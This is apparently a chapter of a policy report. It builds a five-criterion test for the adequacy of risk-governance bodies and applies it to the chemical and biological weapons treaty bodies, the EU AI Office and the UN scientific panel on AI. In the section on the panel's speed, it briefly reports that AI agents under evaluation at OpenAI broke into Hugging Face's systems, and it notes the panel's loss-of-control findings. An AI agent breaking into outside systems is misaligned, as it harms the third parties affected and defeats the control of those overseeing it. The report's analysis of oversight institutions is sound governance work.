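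Governance bodies also rely on industry when they succeed. The FAA delegated work to manufacturers between 2010 and 2017, when US passenger airlines had no fatal crashes, and the Montreal Protocol's successful expert panels drew on industry specialists. Delegation may be safe only when a regulator has enough expertise of its own to catch mistakes.

Comparing plants under the same regulator can help to separate the regulator's failings from the operator's. The Onagawa nuclear plant was closer to the epicentre of the 2011 earthquake than Fukushima Daiichi, but it shut down safely because its owner had built it on higher ground. Both plants were regulated by NISA, which was so weak that safety depended on such decisions by individual companies, and Fukushima's owner had built too low.

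## Scoring mandate, authority and resources

An assessor can combine these kinds of evidence in one test, assembled from parts that people developed for narrower purposes. Nobody has checked whether the assembled test predicts how bodies perform, and the boundaries between its levels are matters of judgement. An assessor would take six steps:

1. State the risk, including how bad an event the body must handle, and list the functions it needs.
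2. Set the level the body must reach on each criterion.
3. Collect evidence from legal texts and, if the body exists, from its work.
4. Score the body on mandate, authority, resources, independence and speed.
5. Compare each score with the required level.
6. Report the uncertainty, including anything the evidence cannot settle.

| Part of the test | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Functions the risk needs | Ho and colleagues' list for AI; Barrett on how many countries must act |
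| Required level | The formula for the share of a risk that a body must remove |
| Scores tied to a provision; the label "not scorable" | Prabhakar and colleagues |
| Levels that two scorers can observe | WHO's indicator for laboratory testing |
| Separate scores for paper and practice | FATF's two sets of grades; Lall's two measures of autonomy |
| No duty to promote the industry; in-house experts | The IAEA's standards; the inquiries into MMS and the FAA |
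| Minimum requirements | Fisher and Sandberg's necessary conditions; the arithmetic of a chain |

The second step turns a percentage into required levels. Suppose a body must remove 99% of a risk, and developers responsible for 5% of that risk would ignore a request for information. A body that can only ask cannot remove more than 95%, so it needs at least the power to demand documents. If those developers would also falsify the documents, it needs the power to inspect. The assessor should write these levels down before scoring anything, because otherwise it is easy to decide that a favourite proposal's scores are high enough.

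### Four levels for five criteria

| Criterion | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | The risk is outside its subject | The risk is within its subject, but a required function is missing | All required functions, with important exemptions | All required functions, with no important exemption |
| Authority | May ask | May demand documents | May inspect | May stop the activity |
| Resources | Under half the staff and money its workload needs | At least half, but not all | Enough for routine work, with its own experts | Enough for routine work and an emergency, secured for several years |
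| Independence | Those it supervises control its leaders, money and information | They control one or two of these, or it also promotes the activity | They control none of these, and it has no duty to promote | As for 3, and they cannot change its protections by themselves |
| Speed | Any one member can block action | It can act, but has no deadline or must wait for a regular meeting | It must act within weeks | It must act within days, and staff rehearse |

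Each level of authority includes the ones before it. If a minister can ban an AI model but nobody in the ministry has the right to see its documents or test it, the ministry scores 1, because the minister would be guessing which models to ban. A power counts only if the company or government concerned cannot lawfully refuse to comply.

An existing body gets two scores on each criterion. The score on paper comes from its legal texts, and the score in practice is the highest level it has reached in real cases or realistic exercises. A proposed body gets only the score on paper.

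| Criterion | Evidence for a proposal | Evidence for an existing body |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Clauses on tasks, members and exemptions | Cases it took up and cases it turned away |
| Authority | Duties on others to comply; who can block a request | Requests that others refused; sites it entered |
| Resources | A funding formula and a staffing plan | Money received, posts filled, size of the backlog |
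| Independence | Rules on appointment, dismissal and budgets | Decisions that went against a powerful party |
| Speed | Deadlines and voting rules | Dates of warnings and of the actions that followed |

A power counts only if the body's governing text contains it, so a founder's speech is not enough. A promise of "adequate funding" scores no points unless it specifies an amount or a formula.

### How many staff the work needs

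Scoring a body's resources requires an estimate of its workload. As an illustration, suppose a body must test frontier AI models from 20 developers. Each developer submits six models or major updates a year, each evaluation takes 120 person-days, and an evaluator works 200 days a year.

20 × 6 × 120 ÷ 200 = 72 staff

The result is sensitive to the length of an evaluation, which is the least certain figure. At 60 person-days the body would need 36 evaluators, and at 240 it would need 144. A body with 50 evaluators could therefore have more than enough people or only about a third of what it needs.

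An annual average also doesn't show busy periods. The 72 evaluators can work about 1,200 person-days a month. If all 20 developers submitted a model in the same month, the evaluations would take two months. If the body had only 30 days, as it might under Hassabis's proposal, it would need about 144 evaluators.

Evaluators are only part of the staff. The best comparison is probably the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out inspections under the chemical weapons treaty. Its staffing plan for 2025 lists 471 fixed-term posts, 103 of them for inspection teams (OPCW, 2024). At the same ratio, a body with 72 evaluators would need about 330 staff. The ratio would not transfer exactly, because the OPCW has 29 posts for language services and 44 for confidentiality and security, and an AI body might need fewer translators but more people to protect the models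 in its care.

### Minimum requirements and averages

As with the chain of steps, an average can hide a fatal weakness. An agency that can test only the models companies choose to submit scores 1 for authority, but if it scores 4 for everything else, it still averages a respectable 3.4. A company with a dangerous model would not submit it, so no other score should offset the agency's lack of power to require submission.

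This reasoning applies only to necessary conditions. Before setting a minimum, the assessor should be able to describe how a body below it would fail. A body that tracks asteroids doesn't need to inspect anyone, so its minimum for authority is 1. Another organisation may supply what a body lacks. An inspectorate that cannot stop an activity may still be adequate if governments reliably act on its findings.

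Multiplying the scores lets a low score pull the total down further, but it also makes the verdict depend on whether the lowest level is numbered 0 or 1, which should not matter. The agency that depends on volunteers has a geometric mean (the fifth root of the product of its five scores) of 3.03, which is still comfortable. If the levels ran from 0 to 3 instead of 1 to 4, its score would be zero.

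There is still a good case for weighted averages. Strength on one criterion sometimes makes up for weakness on another. For example, skilled analysts may find problems in a company's documents that less skilled analysts would need an inspection to discover. Averages also show gradual progress. A body that doubles its staff may prevent many more accidents, even if it still fails because its staffing remains below the minimum.

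Minimum requirements are also vulnerable to scoring errors. If a scorer has a 10% chance of wrongly failing an adequate body on each of five criteria, and the errors are independent, the body has a 41% chance of failing at least one (1 − 0.9⁵). Requiring a second scorer to confirm each failure cuts this to about 5%. But if each scorer misses a real failure on a criterion 10% of the time, requiring confirmation raises the chance of overlooking it from 10% to 19%.

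Averaging also requires someone to choose the weights, and that choice can change which body ranks higher. Suppose body A scores 4 for authority and 2 on each of four other criteria, while body B scores 1 for authority and 3 on each of the others. With equal weights, B wins by 2.6 to 2.4. If authority counts for 30% and the other criteria share the rest equally, A wins by the same margin. The order changes when authority's weight passes 25%, and few people could say with confidence whether it should be 20% or 30%.

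It makes sense to judge adequacy by minimum requirements and to use average scores for narrower purposes, such as tracking a body's progress or choosing between two bodies that both pass. If a reasonable change in the weights would reverse the choice, the assessor should report no clear winner.

### The chemical and biological weapons bodies

The OPCW and the support unit of the Biological Weapons Convention are useful to compare because their treaties prohibit similar things. The risk is that a government secretly makes or uses the weapons. A body guarding against this must verify and investigate, but governments and the UN Security Council can handle enforcement. A minimum score of 3 on every criterion is therefore reasonable.

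**The OPCW** has a broad mandate that covers destroying stockpiles, inspecting the chemical industry and investigating attacks. Rhodes and Kemp point out that the treaty permits some toxic chemicals for law enforcement, and that governments interpret this exemption differently. North Korea has not joined. These gaps keep the mandate at 3.

The OPCW has strong powers on paper. Any member state can demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another. Inspectors can arrive in the country with 12 hours' notice, and only a three-quarters majority of the executive council can stop them. Member states asked the staff to keep "a high standard of readiness" for such inspections, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). The OPCW therefore scores 3 for authority and 4 for speed.

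But no government has used the procedure since the treaty took effect in 1997. The OPCW repeatedly reported gaps in Syria's declarations but could not resolve them. After Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024, inspectors and the new authorities discovered large quantities of undeclared chemical weapons, according to The Times of Israel's *Missing US payments leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*. The OPCW's authority in practice therefore scores 3 for declared sites but closer to 2 for hidden ones. Its speed in practice scores about 3, because its investigators took two weeks to reach the site of the 2018 attack in Douma.

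The OPCW also depends on political support to name those responsible for an attack. In November 2026 Britain had no doubt that Russia had used toxic chemicals in Ukraine, but it still asked other members to back an independent OPCW effort to identify who was responsible, according to the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*.

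The budget shows why an assessor should look at money received as well as money promised. Member states approved €82.9 million for 2026, including €33.2 million for verification (OPCW, 2025). That is 18% more than the roughly €70 million in Rhodes and Kemp's 2019 survey, but OPCW (2025) reported that inflation had eroded the budget's purchasing power for more than a decade before an increase in 2024. The 2026 budget paid for 210 industry inspections, down from 241. In *Administrative and Financial Matters*, the Indian delegation to the OPCW objected that the same money could have covered all 241.

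Deutsch (2026) reported in *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* that a quarter of the OPCW's budget had not arrived by November 2026. One expert told Reuters that by October the United States had paid only 20% of the €17 million it owed for the year, which would leave it responsible for about €13.6 million of the roughly €21 million missing. The OPCW had already used up its €8 million reserve. It had warned in its *Statement at the 56th Session of the Advisory Body* (2024) that a reserve of this size would last less than two months. Its director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, said it would pause operational activities in December to revise its plans, including deployments to Syria. The approved budget might merit a 3, but a body that has to suspend operations scores 2 in practice.

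Late payments also limit the OPCW's independence, whatever the reason for them. In 2002 member states dismissed its first director-general, José Bustani, in the middle of his term after a campaign led by the United States, and an international tribunal later ruled the dismissal unlawful. The OPCW would score 3 on its legal protections alone, but this record lowers the score to 2.

**The support unit for the biological weapons treaty** organises meetings, helps governments exchange information and supports them in carrying out the treaty. It was never meant to do the OPCW's job. It had three staff in the 2019 survey. The BWC Meeting of States Parties' *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025) lists five of the unit's officers and an intern as serving that December's meeting. This is probably close to the whole unit, although the list is not an official headcount.

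The unit also raises money from donors. The European Union has given over €14 million in support of the treaty since 2006, mostly for training and similar help in developing countries, according to UNODA's *European Union support to the Biological Weapons Convention*. Even if the unit had received all of it, it would have averaged about €0.7 million a year, less than 1% of the OPCW's annual budget.

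Procedure is an even bigger obstacle. The December 2025 meeting ended on the first of its three scheduled days because members could not agree on a programme of work or rules of procedure. According to CBW Events, which reports on the treaty's meetings, Russian objections to how observers might take part had reduced every annual meeting since 2022 to a formality. In August 2026, a working group on strengthening the treaty was still revising its draft report (CBW Events, *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections*, 2026). Once the group adopts the report, members still have to consider it at a further conference. The unit scores 1 for speed.

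| Criterion | Minimum | OPCW on paper | OPCW in practice | Biological support unit, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Authority | 3 | 3 | 2–3 | 1 |
| Resources | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Independence | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Speed | 3 | 4 | 3 | 1 |

The OPCW is formally adequate but currently not in practice. If its members paid what they owed, its resources score could probably return to 3 within a year. The support unit fails every criterion as a guard against secret weapons programmes, though it may be adequate as a secretariat, the only role its founders gave it.

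The outcomes don't match the scores. Governments have used chemical weapons several times since the OPCW opened, while biological weapons have not become widespread, a success that CBW Events credits largely to the Biological Weapons Convention. One explanation is that the ban restrains governments, whatever the size of its secretariat. Another is that biological weapons are harder to control on a battlefield. A secret programme could also exist, and a body with no inspectors would struggle to find it.

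### The EU AI Office

The AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, and it acts through this office. The risk here is that a developer sells a model that could help cause a catastrophe. The minimum score is 4 for authority, because no other EU body could order such a model off the whole European market, and 3 for the other criteria.

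Its authority reaches that level on paper. The Commission can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and get access to the source code. It can order a developer to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could face a fine of up to €300 million.

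The mandate scores 3. It covers all the required functions for models on the EU market, wherever the developer is based, but the Act largely exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, as well as military uses. A developer could therefore cause an accident with an unreleased model that the office had no clear right to examine.

The Commission planned for about 140 staff when it set up the office in 2024. Half of them would have to be evaluators to handle the illustrative workload of 20 developers. The office also supports AI innovation and coordinates national authorities, so the share who are evaluators is probably much lower. If a third were evaluators, they could do about 65% of the work, and if a fifth were, about 39%. The real workload may be lighter, especially if the office can rely on some of the developers' own tests, and a staffing plan from 2024 is weak evidence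 of capacity in late 2026. The evidence therefore supports only a score range of 1 to 3.

Independence scores 2. The AI companies do not fund the AI Office or appoint its head, but the Commission promotes AI as well as regulating it, much as Japan's economy ministry did with nuclear power. Speed also scores 2, because the Act sets no general deadline for finishing an investigation. Prabhakar and colleagues add that enforcement is divided between the AI Office, the Commission and national institutions, so it depends on coordination between them.

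| Criterion | Minimum | AI Office on paper |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | 3 | 3 |
| Authority | 4 | 4 |
| Resources | 3 | 1–3 |
| Independence | 3 | 2 |
| Speed | 3 | 2 |

The office's practice cannot be scored yet because it has had enforcement powers for only a few months. The best evidence would be formal steps, such as a binding demand for information, an evaluation the developer did not want, or an order to change a model. Friendly meetings with developers would be weak evidence, since the office could already hold those before August 2026.

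Unlike most international bodies, the office has legal power as its strongest feature. The remedies are fairly modest. The Commission could move enforcement into a separate unit that does no promotional work, set itself a deadline of a few months, and publish how many people evaluate models. It could do much of this without a new law.

### A proposed international AI agency

Ho and colleagues proposed four model institutions in 2023. One of them, the Advanced AI Governance Organization, would set safety standards, help governments apply them and perhaps monitor compliance. National authorities could act on its findings, so a minimum score of 3 for authority is enough.

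The word "perhaps" makes a large difference to its score. If the organisation only set standards and gave advice, it would score 1 for authority. A duty on governments to report to it would raise this to 2, and the right to inspect data centres would raise it to 3. Its mandate would score 2 without monitoring and probably 3 with it. The proposal sets no budget, staff numbers, rules for dismissing leaders or deadlines, so resources, independence and speed cannot be scored. Ho and colleagues were comparing types of institution, not drafting a treaty, so these gaps are not a flaw in their work.

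The verdict is "undetermined", and the most useful result is a list of clauses that a treaty would need:

- a right to inspect data centres without the owner's consent
- compulsory contributions large enough for the expected number of evaluations
- fixed terms for leaders, with dismissal only for misconduct
- a deadline for decisions, and no veto for a single member

Even then, a country with a leading developer could stay out. The assessor should therefore state which countries the verdict assumes will join.

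Some proposals are detailed enough to earn a low score. *International AI Institutions* describes a Global AI Observatory that Geoff Mulgan and others proposed in 2023. Its six activities include a database of incidents, a registry of important AI systems, model laws and an annual report. None of the six would let it compel a company to disclose anything, so as a guard against dangerous models it would score 1 for authority. A vaguer plan could avoid that score by leaving its powers unspecified. An assessor should never treat "not scorable" as a middling score, because that would give drafters a reason to say as little as possible.

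### Agreement between scorers

Two assessors should score each body separately, from the same documents, before they discuss it. The simplest measure of agreement is how often they give the same score, but this can mislead when nearly every body gets the same result. Cohen's kappa, a statistic that the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

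Here *p*ₒ is the share of cases in which the scorers agree, and *p*ₑ is the share in which they would agree by chance, given how often each scorer uses each score. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

Suppose two scorers decide whether 50 bodies meet a minimum. They both pass 20, both fail 20 and disagree on 10. They agree 80% of the time and would agree 50% of the time by chance, so kappa is 0.6. Now suppose they both pass 40 and each fails five that the other passes. They still agree 80% of the time, but because each passes 90% of the bodies, they would agree 82% of the time by chance, so kappa is −0.11. The scoring is meant to find inadequate bodies, and the two scorers don't agree on any.

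On a four-level scale, a disagreement between 1 and 4 is worse than one between 2 and 3, and weighted kappa counts it more heavily. In the common quadratic form, a gap of three levels counts nine times as much as a gap of one. Kappa, weighted or not, needs dozens of cases, so assessors have to test their scales on a large group of existing bodies. For a single body, they should publish the scores each of them gave. A disagreement needs the most attention when one score meets the minimum and the other doesn't, because it changes the verdict.

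When scorers disagree, the level is often badly written. If one scorer gives the OPCW a 2 for authority in practice and the other a 3, they probably disagree about whether an inspection power counts when nobody has used it against a hidden site. A clearer rule would settle that. But high agreement doesn't prove the scores are right. For example, the experts who reviewed Japan's nuclear regulator in 2007 jointly found it effectively independent.

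### Drafters who write to the test

Drafters who know the scales can write clauses to earn marks. A treaty might give inspectors access to "all relevant facilities" in one clause and let the host government define "relevant" in another. A charter might promise decisions within seven days but start the clock only when every member agrees that an emergency exists. A scorer who searched for the words "inspect" and "days" would give both texts high marks.

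Scorers can check a body's powers by working through a scenario. Suppose a developer refuses to hand over a model on a Friday evening, and its government supports the refusal. The scorers look in the body's governing text for who can act, what they can order, who can block them and when the deadline expires. They lower the score for each step that no clause covers. If they choose the scenarios only after the text is finished, the drafters can't write clauses to fit them.

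Drafting a treaty to score well is not always bad, because a body given a genuine right of inspection only to raise its score from 2 to 3 still has that right. The danger comes from provisions that governments readily accept because they never expect anyone to use them. The OPCW's challenge inspections may have become such a provision, even though the governments that negotiated them probably took them seriously. A treaty could reduce this danger by requiring a few short-notice inspections every year, chosen by lot, so that inspectors can use their powers without one government having to accuse another.

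## Applying the test to AI advisory councils

An advisory council on AI scores 1 for authority, because it may ask and recommend, but nobody has to comply. Nearly every advisory council gets the same score, so a government can't use it to judge whether a particular council is any good.

### Whether advisers should face the test at all

One view is that the test does not apply to advisers. People don't think less of a weather service's forecasts because it can't close a beach. Giving advisers powers might even make their advice worse. Companies may talk more freely to scientists who can't fine them, and if a council's findings were binding, governments would fight harder over who sat on it. Similarly, the United Nations' *FAQ* about its own scientific panel on AI says that the panel "will not set rules, enforce standards or prescribe policy".

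Critics argue that a minister under pressure to act on a danger can appoint a council within weeks, at little cost and without upsetting the industry, then cite it whenever anyone asks what the government has done. If assessors excuse advisers from the test, a government can escape it by choosing the weakest kind of body. These critics therefore think that whatever a government offers as its answer to a risk should have to deal with the whole risk.

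The disagreement mostly disappears if assessors ask separately whether the council assesses and warns well enough, and whether some other body, with the powers that advisers lack, does the rest of the work of managing the risk. A council can do its own job well enough even if the government that created it has failed to ensure that the rest gets done.

The second question matters more when governments ignore most warnings. Suppose a council spots 95% of dangers in time, but governments act on only one warning in five. Together they stop at most 19% of the dangers. A perfect council would raise this limit to 20%. If governments instead acted on half of the existing council's warnings, the limit would rise to 47.5%.

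Authority also matters to the first question, because it includes the power to obtain information as well as to give orders. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes, cannot ground an aircraft or change a rule. But it can demand documents and inspect wreckage, and the transportation secretary must answer its recommendations in writing within 90 days. It would score 3 for authority. An assessor can therefore ask whether the founders of an AI council that scores 1 were right to give it so little authority.

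### The UN's scientific panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. The same resolution set up the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum where governments discuss AI with companies, researchers and campaigners. The panel writes the Dialogue a yearly report on the opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI, and it can publish shorter briefs when it sees a need.

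More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied to join the panel. Three UN bodies reviewed the candidates, and the Secretary-General, António Guterres, proposed 40 of them, considering their expertise and the balance between regions, disciplines and sexes. No country may have more than two members. The General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 for three years, and the United States wanted a recorded vote, according to Business Standard's *New AI panel to give insights on opportunities, risks and impacts* (2026). The United States and Paraguay voted against, and 117 countries voted in favour.

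The United States objected to more than the choice of members. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, had told the Security Council that the United States rejected all attempts by international bodies to take central control of AI or govern it globally. The panel has no such power, and two of its members are American scientists who serve in a personal capacity. But the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers, so the government best placed to act on the panel's warnings is one that opposed the panel.

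China urged the UN's scientific panel on AI to treat help for countries with less AI capacity as a "core issue", while Britain stressed independence and scientific rigour, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. Ukraine supported the initiative but worried about a conflict of interest involving an expert nominated by Russia.

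The resolution provided no new money and asked Guterres to arrange staff support "within existing resources". When he presented the 40 names, a journalist pointed out that the UN was running out of cash, and Guterres replied that he was sure there were many ways to find funding (*Secretary-General's Press Conference on the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence*). In its preliminary report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) thanks Germany, Japan, Spain and the private Omidyar Network Fund for contributions without which it could not have done its work. It also lists a secretariat of 21 people. Nine are rapporteurs from various UN bodies and three help with editing and drafting, but the list does not show how many work for the panel full-time.

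The panel first met on 3 March 2026 and published its preliminary report on 1 July, after more than 60 virtual meetings and one three-day in-person meeting. Its members found that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI systems are lacking, and that the institutions needed to assess capability and risk independently "remain embryonic". Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) highlights the panel's finding that by the time the evidence for a policy is clear, it may be too late to act.

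Governments received the report days before the first Global Dialogue, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Like the panel, the Dialogue has no power to regulate or enforce. A delegate alarmed by the report could take it home to a government with those powers, but no government had to reply to it.

The panel's mandate is to analyse existing research, and it has no right to see what companies have not published. This is a serious limitation in a field where developers test their own models. *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, by Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), points out that the panel criticises developers for assessing themselves but relies heavily on evidence from developers and groups close to them. One of their examples, the estimated doubling time for the length of tasks AI agents can complete, is weaker than it looks, because the best-known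 estimate comes from METR, which is not a developer. But METR depends on companies for access to unreleased models, and those companies can redact its evidence, as Anthropic did in October 2026.

### Independence from states, companies and the UN

A scientific panel needs some connection to governments, or they will ignore it. In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke describes the difficulty as balancing political legitimacy with scientific credibility. He knows how the panel's founders handled this problem because he negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries. Governments tend to trust advice when they helped frame the questions and can see their own circumstances in the answers, but scientists are credible only if they can report findings that governments dislike.

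Governments could not agree on detailed principles for the UN's AI panel. Developing countries wanted a light administrative role for governments and more say over nominations, while rich countries opposed any channel through which governments might influence the panel. They passed a vague resolution that did not settle how the panel would adopt rules of procedure, so the two co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs have to write the rules and apply them. Oweke considers this a heavy burden for experts who mostly meet online and don't know UN politics, but it also leaves them free to choose how they work. He thinks the panel can earn legitimacy by being open about how it makes these decisions.

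An earlier proposal would have given outsiders a more formal role. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) recommended an advisory council that could amend the panel's report and would approve the final text, by a two-thirds vote if it could not reach consensus. This would have increased political support without giving any single member a veto, but it would also have let a large enough majority weaken a finding. Currently, nobody at the UN reviews or approves the panel's findings.

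Companies are a more likely source of influence. Four of the 40 members have their main job at a US technology company, according to Oweke, who doubts that governments can fully shield the panel from the industry. Members must disclose potential conflicts of interest, but Tucker and colleagues want the declarations published, as the European Medicines Agency does in a searchable database. They also want to know how much each donor gave and on what conditions. They add that none of this is evidence of capture.

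The panel's relationship with the UN is also awkward. Oweke reports that governments did not want the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies to run the secretariat, because UN agencies compete for money and influence over AI. The head of that office still coordinates the secretariat. As a safeguard, the three people who help with drafting answer to the panel on content.

*UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It* (McNeil, 2026) questions whether the panel can be as independent as it claims. Its members describe their mandate as "strictly scientific, non-political". McNeil replies that someone has to make political choices about what counts as an opportunity or a risk and which deserves more attention. He finds the panel's assumptions consistent with years of UN policy that treats the worldwide spread of AI as inevitable. For example, the panel's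 members warn that a few companies control the technology but favour a global AI fund that might depend on the same companies for computing power and expertise.

McNeil shows that the panel agrees with the UN, but forty experts could reach the same view without the UN's influence. Tucker and colleagues argue that the panel puts frontier AI and catastrophic risk first and neglects the everyday harms of existing systems. An outsider can't settle either dispute without knowing how the panel chose its topics and what its members disagreed about. Publishing summaries of its meetings, as Tucker and colleagues recommend, would take little effort and make both criticisms easier to check.

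### Scoring the panel as an adviser

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is due to publish its next annual report for the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, according to its *Preliminary Report* page. If the length of task that leading models can complete keeps doubling every four months, the tasks they can complete will become five to six times as long in the ten months between the reports. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) takes six or seven years over each assessment, long enough for at least 18 doublings at that rate.

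The panel can move faster when something goes wrong. In July 2026, AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Ten weeks later the panel published a brief on the breach. At the same doubling rate, models' task length would have grown by about half in that time. According to a press release from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel found that stopping this incident did not guarantee that people can reliably control AI agents. Such briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than the annual report, as Oweke notes, so the panel gives up some reliability for speed.

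The table scores the panel only on its own job, which is to assess the risks of AI and warn about them.

| Criterion | Minimum for an adviser | On paper | In practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Authority | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Resources | 3 | 1 | 2–3 |
| Independence | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Speed | 3 | 2 | 2–3 |

The panel's mandate includes both functions, with an important exemption for military AI. The minimum for authority is 2 because some of the best evidence about new models is in companies' unpublished tests. The resolution specifies neither a sum nor a formula for funding, so the panel scores 1 for resources on paper. It has since produced a report and a brief, but needed donations to do so. It scores 2 for speed on paper because no rule sets a deadline for responding to an emergency, and ten weeks only just counts as acting within weeks.

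Four of the five scores are below the minimum, but two of these have the same cause. The panel falls short on both independence and authority because companies control its information. A right to demand documents would raise both scores to the minimum.

With its present powers, the panel can tell governments what the published evidence shows, and it did this quickly in 2026. It is less suited to being the "early-warning system" that UN officials call it, because a company may know about a dangerous capability for months before anyone publishes research on it. Another body could fill this gap. National institutes that test unreleased models, for example, could send the panel their results in confidence.

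### Who acts on the panel's warnings

An incomplete collection of bodies does the rest of the work. The EU AI Office can demand information and order a model off the European market. The US federal government relies mainly on voluntary commitments. Yoshua Bengio, one of the panel's co-chairs, spoke to the Security Council in September 2026. According to IPS Journal, he was the only speaker from outside government and the AI industry. Its writer had asked years earlier who would be in charge if AI went wrong, and still has no answer.

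The US and China, which have nearly all the leading developers, have discussed warning each other about serious incidents. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reports that their officials talked about an emergency mechanism in September, but that it was not yet in operation by mid-November. Until then they relied largely on direct contact between senior officials. That may work if the right people can be reached, but it is fragile and does nothing for the other countries an accident might affect.

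The answer to the second question is therefore no, at least for a model released outside Europe. Guterres's call in November for a global framework suggests he agrees advice isn't enough. He also said that many countries lack the expertise to assess AI systems themselves, according to TechCentral.ie's *UN chief Guterres calls for global framework to manage risks*.

This does not mean that the panel is to blame. Critics often suspect that advisory bodies take the place of something stronger, which assumes that something stronger would otherwise have been created. That seems unlikely here, because the United States voted against a panel that could only write reports and would hardly have accepted an inspectorate. The suspicion is more plausible within a single country, where a government with a majority could have passed a law but chose to appoint a committee.

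### The High-level Advisory Body and the agency it did not recommend

The idea for the panel came from another group of advisers. In October 2023 Guterres appointed a High-level Advisory Body on AI with 39 members. It finished its work in September 2024 with a report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, which made seven recommendations:

- an international scientific panel on AI
- a regular policy dialogue between governments
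- an exchange for AI standards
- a network to build countries' capacity in AI
- a global fund for AI
- a framework for governing AI data
- a small AI office in the UN secretariat

Governments adopted the first two recommendations within a year, almost as proposed. The UN already had a technology envoy, whose office became the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies in 2025 and now does some of what the advisers wanted from an AI office. The recommendations that needed large sums or detailed technical cooperation have moved more slowly. The fund was still a proposal when McNeil wrote about it in July 2026. He adds that the Advisory Body's warnings about the concentration of power over AI were largely missing from the Global Digital Compact, the agreement on digital policy that UN members adopted in September 2024.

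This is a good record for an advisory body, since few temporary committees have had two of their main recommendations turned into permanent institutions. But governments were quickest to accept the advice that required the least of them, and both new institutions can only conduct studies and hold discussions.

The Advisory Body also considered recommending an international AI agency but decided against it at that stage. Its members thought that if the risks became more serious and more concentrated, states might need an institution with powers to monitor, verify and enforce. They did not say how serious the risks would have to be, or who would decide that such an institution was needed.

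In its September 2026 brief, the scientific panel suggested that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security, which sounds close to the situation the Advisory Body had in mind. But the Advisory Body no longer exists, and the panel is not allowed to prescribe policy. Guterres told the panel's members at their first meeting that their work was scientific, whereas the earlier body's had been policy-oriented (*Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*). Finland, Norway and their supporters have taken up the question of an agency on their own initiative, but a standing group assigned to review it every year would be more dependable.

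### How climate and ozone advice reaches a decision

The IPCC and the Montreal Protocol's expert panels on the ozone layer both assess published evidence and cannot order anyone to do anything, but their work is handled differently once it is finished.

The IPCC's scientists write long assessments, and governments then approve the summary for policymakers line by line. Tucker and colleagues regard this as the IPCC's most serious independence problem, because a single government can hold up a sentence it dislikes. But governments also find it harder to dispute the science later, since they all accepted the wording. The finished report goes to climate negotiations in which countries decide by consensus and largely set their own targets, so a government that endorsed the whole summary can still expand its coal mines.

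The Montreal Protocol connects advice to decisions much more tightly. Its members must review their controls at least every four years, using evidence from expert panels on science, environmental effects, and technology and economics. Governments do not negotiate the text of these panels' reports. Members can then vote to tighten the limits on chemicals the treaty already covers. This takes a two-thirds majority that includes most rich and most developing members, and the decision binds even those who voted against it. In practice, members have always agreed without a vote, though the possibility of losing one may have made stubborn members more willing to compromise.

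Monitoring can also lead to action between reviews. In 2018 researchers reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned gas that destroys ozone, had been rising for several years. Later studies traced much of the increase to eastern China. The treaty's members took up the matter, the Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers, and by 2019 emissions had fallen sharply.

| | IPCC | Ozone panels | UN AI panel |
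|---|---|---|---|
| Main reports | Every six or seven years | At least every four years | Every year, plus briefs |
| Who approves the summary | Governments, line by line | The experts | The experts |
| Who receives the advice | Climate negotiators | Members of the Montreal Protocol | The Global Dialogue |
| Must anyone respond? | No fixed duty to change policy | Yes, members must review their controls | No |
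| Can a majority make new limits binding? | No | Yes, for chemicals already covered | No |

Ozone-destroying chemicals had cheap substitutes, so the treaty's success doesn't prove that its design would work for AI. But the comparison shows that advisers don't need more powers of their own for their advice to matter. The IPCC assesses its subject about as thoroughly as any body could, yet climate policy falls short because the bodies that should act on its findings are weak.

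Like the ozone panels, the AI panel is free from government editing, but governments can ignore its advice, as they can the IPCC's. They could improve on this without creating an agency by promising to answer each of the panel's main findings in writing within 90 days, as the US transportation secretary must do for crash investigators. A refusal would then at least be on record, with reasons others could examine.

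### Councils inside companies

Advisers inside a company have the opposite problem. They can see unpublished information if the company lets them, but their council depends on the company for its existence.

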